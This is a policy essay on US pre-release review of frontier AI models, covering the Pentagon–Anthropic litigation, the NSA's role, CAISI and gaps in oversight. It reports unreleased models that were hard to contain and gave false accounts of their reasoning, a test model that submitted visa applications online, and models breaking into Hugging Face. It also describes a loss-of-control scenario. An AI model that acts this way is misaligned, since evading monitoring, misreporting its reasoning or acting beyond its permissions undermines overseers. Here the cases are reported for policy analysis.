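The Defense Department had already tried to exclude Anthropic by then. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI attack people without human control.

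In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, too many for its staff to read, and use a model to turn them into a profile of each person. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not rule that out.

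The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The department objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Elected governments set the rules for armed forces, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to negotiate with a company. But the department was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch.

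On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

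### What made Anthropic a supply chain risk?

Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports linked the incident to the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the incident was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department the company did not object to that use.

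Once the department is running a model, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and the government did not dispute this in Lin's court. The department had a better argument about future models. It has to replace Claude with newer versions to keep up, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

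However, the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Lin noted that the department had not explained why those tests would miss a dangerous change. This is awkward for the government, because pre-release review also relies on tests to reveal what a model will do. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since it is far easier to show through testing that a model can hack a network than to rule out a hidden flaw. But if the department doubts that its tests can catch a harmful change in Claude, it should be equally cautious about declaring any other model safe.

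The government's behaviour also made its fears less convincing. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The following month, according to Resilient Cyber's *Newsletter 94*, Axios reported that the NSA, part of the same department, was using Mythos Preview. The government's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

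### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August, Judge Lin | 25 September, two votes to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, even with good motives |
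| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy, led to the exclusion |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but thought that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that a contractor who openly enforces its terms is doing something different. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

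Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about supply chain security. Almost any software company can change its next product in a way a customer dislikes, so the majority's reading would let the government label almost any of them a risk.

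On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. No decision had been reported by early December. Until the court decides, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

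The dispute makes the NSA's role in the review harder for developers to trust. Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and the NSA, which is part of his department, now decides whether Anthropic's next model is a covered frontier model. The NSA may judge the model entirely by its test score, but Anthropic could not easily tell whether the dispute had influenced the decision, because the test and the threshold are secret and there is no appeal. The NSA might also be too lenient with a company whose model the military badly wants.

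### Why use the NSA at all?

The NSA has information that civilian testers don't. To judge how much a model would help a foreign intelligence service, reviewers need to know what that service can already do, and much of that information is classified. A model that writes a certain kind of exploit is less worrying if Russian hackers have had such exploits for years. The NSA can also compare a model's abilities with those of its own hackers, and it has secure buildings and cleared staff for handling dangerous software.

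Removing the NSA from the review wouldn't remove its interest in the models. It had Mythos Preview before the executive order, and under Memorandum 11 it should get other new models quickly. The review gives it access perhaps a few weeks earlier, which is still useful for hacking, but much less so than if the review were the NSA's only way to get a model.

Separating the two jobs has been proposed before. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Barack Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016, reasoning that each could learn from the other. The merger probably makes its staff better at finding dangerous abilities, but it doesn't help outsiders trust the result, because the people who know an exploit best may also want to use it.

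Civilian testers can do much of the technical work. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry, did so in its Zero Energy tests and published the mistakes in its own set-up, so outsiders could judge how far to trust the results. The NSA is most useful for the parts of a review that need secret knowledge, and it can do those without making the final decision alone.

### Independent assessors or CAISI

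Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists starts from the NSA director's two roles in the review, setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. With nobody else involved, Liu argues, no qualified outsider can catch an error. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are research organisations that do long-term work for the government under special contracts. Liu suggests four:

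- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services after an outside assessment.

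Adding an assessor would take time and money. Liu considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department. Time may be the bigger problem, since a week-long handover would use up almost a quarter of a 30-day review. The centres could avoid some delay by checking the NSA's benchmark before any model arrives and testing each model alongside the NSA.

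The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Liu sees an advantage in their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmarking, but a centre that depends on the Defense Department for contracts may hesitate to contradict it. The centre could still catch technical mistakes, but it would be less likely to object if the NSA kept a useful flaw secret or treated an unpopular company harshly. A civilian sponsor could reduce this problem. NIST already sponsors a research centre of this kind for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs.

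The government could also put CAISI in charge, since it already tests unreleased models and does not gather intelligence. *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in May, while the White House was still planning the review, officials discussed bringing CAISI back into the process after the administration had sidelined it. Trump ultimately required the departments only to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that it was unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, so a larger role for CAISI may still be possible.

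Biden's 2024 memorandum split the testing between CAISI's predecessor and the NSA. A similar arrangement today could let CAISI, a civilian body, decide which models qualify, using the NSA's evidence. CAISI would need more cleared staff and secure facilities, and it would have to be able to question the NSA's findings, or the NSA would in effect be making the decision.

CAISI has a different conflict of interest. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and also imposed the June restrictions. A commerce secretary might press CAISI to clear an American company's product quickly, or to supply evidence for a restriction he already wanted. Congress could protect CAISI by fixing its director's term and giving it the final say on its technical findings. An inspector general could also help by checking what happens to the flaws that reviewers find. The logs that the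 August framework reportedly requires should already contain much of the evidence.

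## Which models and dangers does the review miss?

Executive Order 14409 set up a review for models that are good at hacking and that a developer plans to release. The review therefore does not cover models that are dangerous in other ways, that developers keep for their own use, or that foreign companies publish. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers can decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find every risk. For a few weeks in autumn 2026, the White House asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them.

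### Dangers other than hacking

Suppose a developer builds a model that is mediocre at hacking but gives expert help with making a nerve agent. The NSA's threshold is based only on hacking ability, so the model would not count as a covered frontier model. The developer could skip the 30-day review and the trusted-partner stage without violating the order.

CAISI could test such a model if the developer had signed one of its agreements. NIST describes these as agreements on national security testing, and Lutnick's instructions to CAISI name biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. But CAISI could not stop the release, whatever it found.

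CAISI's independence is also in doubt. When it announced the agreements in May, its new director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential, according to the news site MeriTalk. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an AP story carried by PBS News, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Nobody has shown that this changed a test result, but it could let the White House hear about an awkward finding early enough to press for a different one.

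CAISI's public list of risks does not mention loss of control, in which a model evades its developer's monitoring, copies itself or pursues a goal nobody gave it. The agreements allow joint research, so CAISI could study the problem with a willing developer. In October, CAISI published advice with the NSA and CISA on containing models, but that advice is about preventing accidents during tests and does not help decide whether a model is fit for release.

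Of these dangers, chemical weapons have the clearest connection with military intelligence. The British government blames GRU officers for the 2018 nerve-agent attack on a former spy in Salisbury. The GRU has access to state laboratories, so a model would probably help it less than it would help a smaller service. Loss of control is mostly a separate problem, because it can happen without a foreign service being involved. But a developer that can't tell what its own model is doing may also be slow to notice that a foreign service is using it.

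The administration could add thresholds for biology and chemistry, and its new AI task force may consider this. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force will commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity. However, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

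More thresholds would do little about the other intelligence work that Anthropic has documented, such as translating a recruiter's messages or compiling files on people. Almost any recent model can do these jobs, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover nearly every model on the market. The NSA may want coverage close to that broad. A top official there said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). With that access, the NSA could judge what each new model adds to espionage, but it would also have more models to use for its own espionage. For translation and profiling, a developer's checks on its customers probably matter more than any test of the model.

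### Models that stay inside the company

The 30-day review period is counted back from the planned release date. If a developer never plans to release a model, the period has no date to be counted from, and the order does not require the developer to tell officials about the model.

Researchers had warned about this gap. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted that companies would first deploy the most advanced systems internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that the scope of American and European rules in 2025 was ambiguous, which could let internal systems escape them. They also criticised rules that assess a system only once. The review under the order has the same weakness, since a company can keep improving a model after officials have seen it.

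Anthropic and OpenAI now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes left out their reasoning or gave a false account of it, which makes them harder to monitor. Some employees want to keep future models internal, and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

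These sources are anonymous, and people who want their employer to slow down have a reason to describe its models in alarming terms. But part of the account is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were also unreleased. In the replies that Mills reports, neither company denies having stronger models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

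A review tied to release could even encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. Some people suggest that developers do this anyway and sell products based on the models. For example, a company could use its model to find flaws in a hospital's software and sell the hospital a list of them, without giving it access to the model. It is unclear whether the order would treat this as a release.

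Limiting a model to a company's employees blocks the easiest kind of misuse, because a foreign intelligence service can't open an account to use it. The service would have to recruit an employee, break in, or steal the model.

Officials could ask to test a model once a developer's staff begin to rely on it, instead of waiting for its release. They would then have to retest it as it changed. In February, the British institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, the tasks would become about 56% longer between quarterly tests.

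Americans for Responsible Innovation wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Officials would then at least be more likely to learn of a strong internal model. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

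The Joint Commitment that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September may already cover the companies' internal use of their models, because its internal controls and outside audits do not depend on a release. Each company also promised to have a board committee read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But the accord is voluntary, and it says only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

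The government has been firmer about accidents. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The task force then declared that AI companies must report and fix such incidents but named no penalty for failing to, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Emil Michael, who wrote the Defense Department's memo against Anthropic, will build the reporting system.

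This duty covers models still in testing, which may never go through the 30-day review. But under it, officials hear about a model only after something has gone wrong. The State Department learned of the first visa application more than four months after the model sent it.

### Stolen weights

A military-intelligence service would gain more from stealing a model's weights than from using the model as a customer, because it could remove the safeguards and the developer could not cut off its access. Export controls would not help, because they depend on people applying for a licence before a transfer.

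The size of a model gives it some protection against theft. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, which makes a one-terabyte file. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same copy would take more than nine days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing. A cap would not stop an insider who can remove the cap or carry the model out on a storage drive.

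The state hackers and military researchers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 and 2026 reached its models through accounts, relayed requests or stolen access keys. None of those cases involved stolen weights, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a developer can't see what anyone does with a stolen copy of its model.

An unreleased internal model is probably the most valuable target for theft, and the review does nothing to protect it. A review could slightly increase the risk if the developer had to put a copy on government systems. The security help that Memorandum 11 calls for would be more useful, and officials can offer it long before a release. The Congressional Research Service notes that this help covers data centres and could include joint testing and technical support. For example, officials could have a team try to steal a dummy file the same size as the model.

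Developers can also improve security before a dangerous model exists. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the main stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

A foreign intelligence service doesn't need to steal an American model if it can download one that is nearly as good. The August framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and US agencies have no right to see a Chinese company's model before it comes out.

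The value of restricting an American model therefore depends on how far behind the alternatives are. CAISI's results put GLM-5.2 about four months behind at hacking and DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a broader mix of skills. On The Last Ones, the British institute's practice network, Kimi K3 from July got about as far as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which suggests a lag of roughly five months.

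These figures predate OpenAI's Astra models, so the gap may have grown since. A single figure for the lag can also understate the gap in a particular skill. At building exploits, for example, Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the top American models.

A government restriction on a model delays an adversary until the restriction ends or the adversary can get an equally capable model elsewhere, whichever comes first.

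| Length of restriction | Delay if the lag is four months | Delay if the lag is eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days (the June controls) | 18 days | 18 days |
| 2 months (about a full review and a 30-day partner stage) | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |

In the 12-month case with a four-month lag, the adversary would have an equal model for eight months while most American defenders were still waiting for theirs.

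The table assumes the adversary could use the American model freely from the day of its release. Safeguards and customer checks would normally prevent some of that use, so the delay is usually worth less in practice. But a restriction might also lengthen the lag by slowing distillation.

Early figures suggest that four months may not be enough to patch the most important systems. By 22 May, 45 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had patched only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. At that pace they would fix about 200 in four months and 400 in eight. Organisations then have to install the patches, which many failed to do before the WannaCry attack.

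However, maintainers can fix the worst flaws first, and a partner can use the same model to help write the patch. A few months could significantly help a major operating system or a well-run bank, but would do much less for an old hospital network whose owner rarely installs updates.

Critics reply that restrictions mainly burden defenders, because a spy can switch to another model while a hospital that follows the rules loses a tool. This was a good criticism of the June order, because weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests, and most of the state hackers in Anthropic's reports relied on old techniques. It is less convincing for Mythos Preview in April, which was far better than earlier models at building exploits.

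A restriction is better if it gives many defenders a head start, but for its first two weeks the June order also cut off the security teams using Mythos 5.

CAISI can't review Chinese models before release, but it can test them soon afterward. CAISI and the British institute published their assessment of Kimi K3 within about a week of its release. Officials could use the measured lag as a deadline for patching and as the longest time they would restrict an American model. They could also add American open-weight models to the August framework. Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The channel would not give either country an early look at the other's models.

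### The dispute over Britain's testers

Leading developers have voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release. That arrangement nearly broke down in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, and said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

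Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That last claim is hard to check. The institute tested Fable 5 before its June launch, but the US government helped test it too and may have gone first.

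The request may have come too late for some models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 that day (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute could presumably still use the public versions, but it would lose the chance to find problems before launch. It might also lose access to the versions without safeguards, which it needs to measure a model's full ability.

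By 11 October the administration was again allowing developers to give Britain early access, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, so at least OpenAI was cooperating. Meanwhile, the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

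A second tester is useful because every team misses things. If two independent teams each have a 60% chance of finding a particular jailbreak, there is an 84% chance that at least one finds it. Teams that use the same methods tend to miss the same things, so a second team adds most if it works differently. With Fable 5, for example, the British institute's short test made progress towards a universal jailbreak, while a much longer bug bounty found none.

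The institute also publishes more about its tests of American models than CAISI does. And the British government isn't fighting Anthropic in court, so its findings about the company's models may be easier to trust.

Wider access also carries risks, because a foreign intelligence service could break into the institute's network or recruit an employee. It would especially want a version without safeguards. The risk is lower if the institute tests the model on the developer's servers, because the weights then stay with the company. The GRU is also much less likely to get the model through the institute than through a long list of commercial customers.

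British testers might also learn about a flaw in American military systems before the Pentagon had fixed it. That is a fair reason for US agencies to start a few days earlier, but a weaker one for a long delay, because both countries use much of the same software and a British report could speed up the patch.

The two governments could test new models at the same time under shared security rules. They already work together on Chinese models. If a developer allowed 30 days for testing, taking equal turns would give each government only 15 days, while testing in parallel would give both the full 30.
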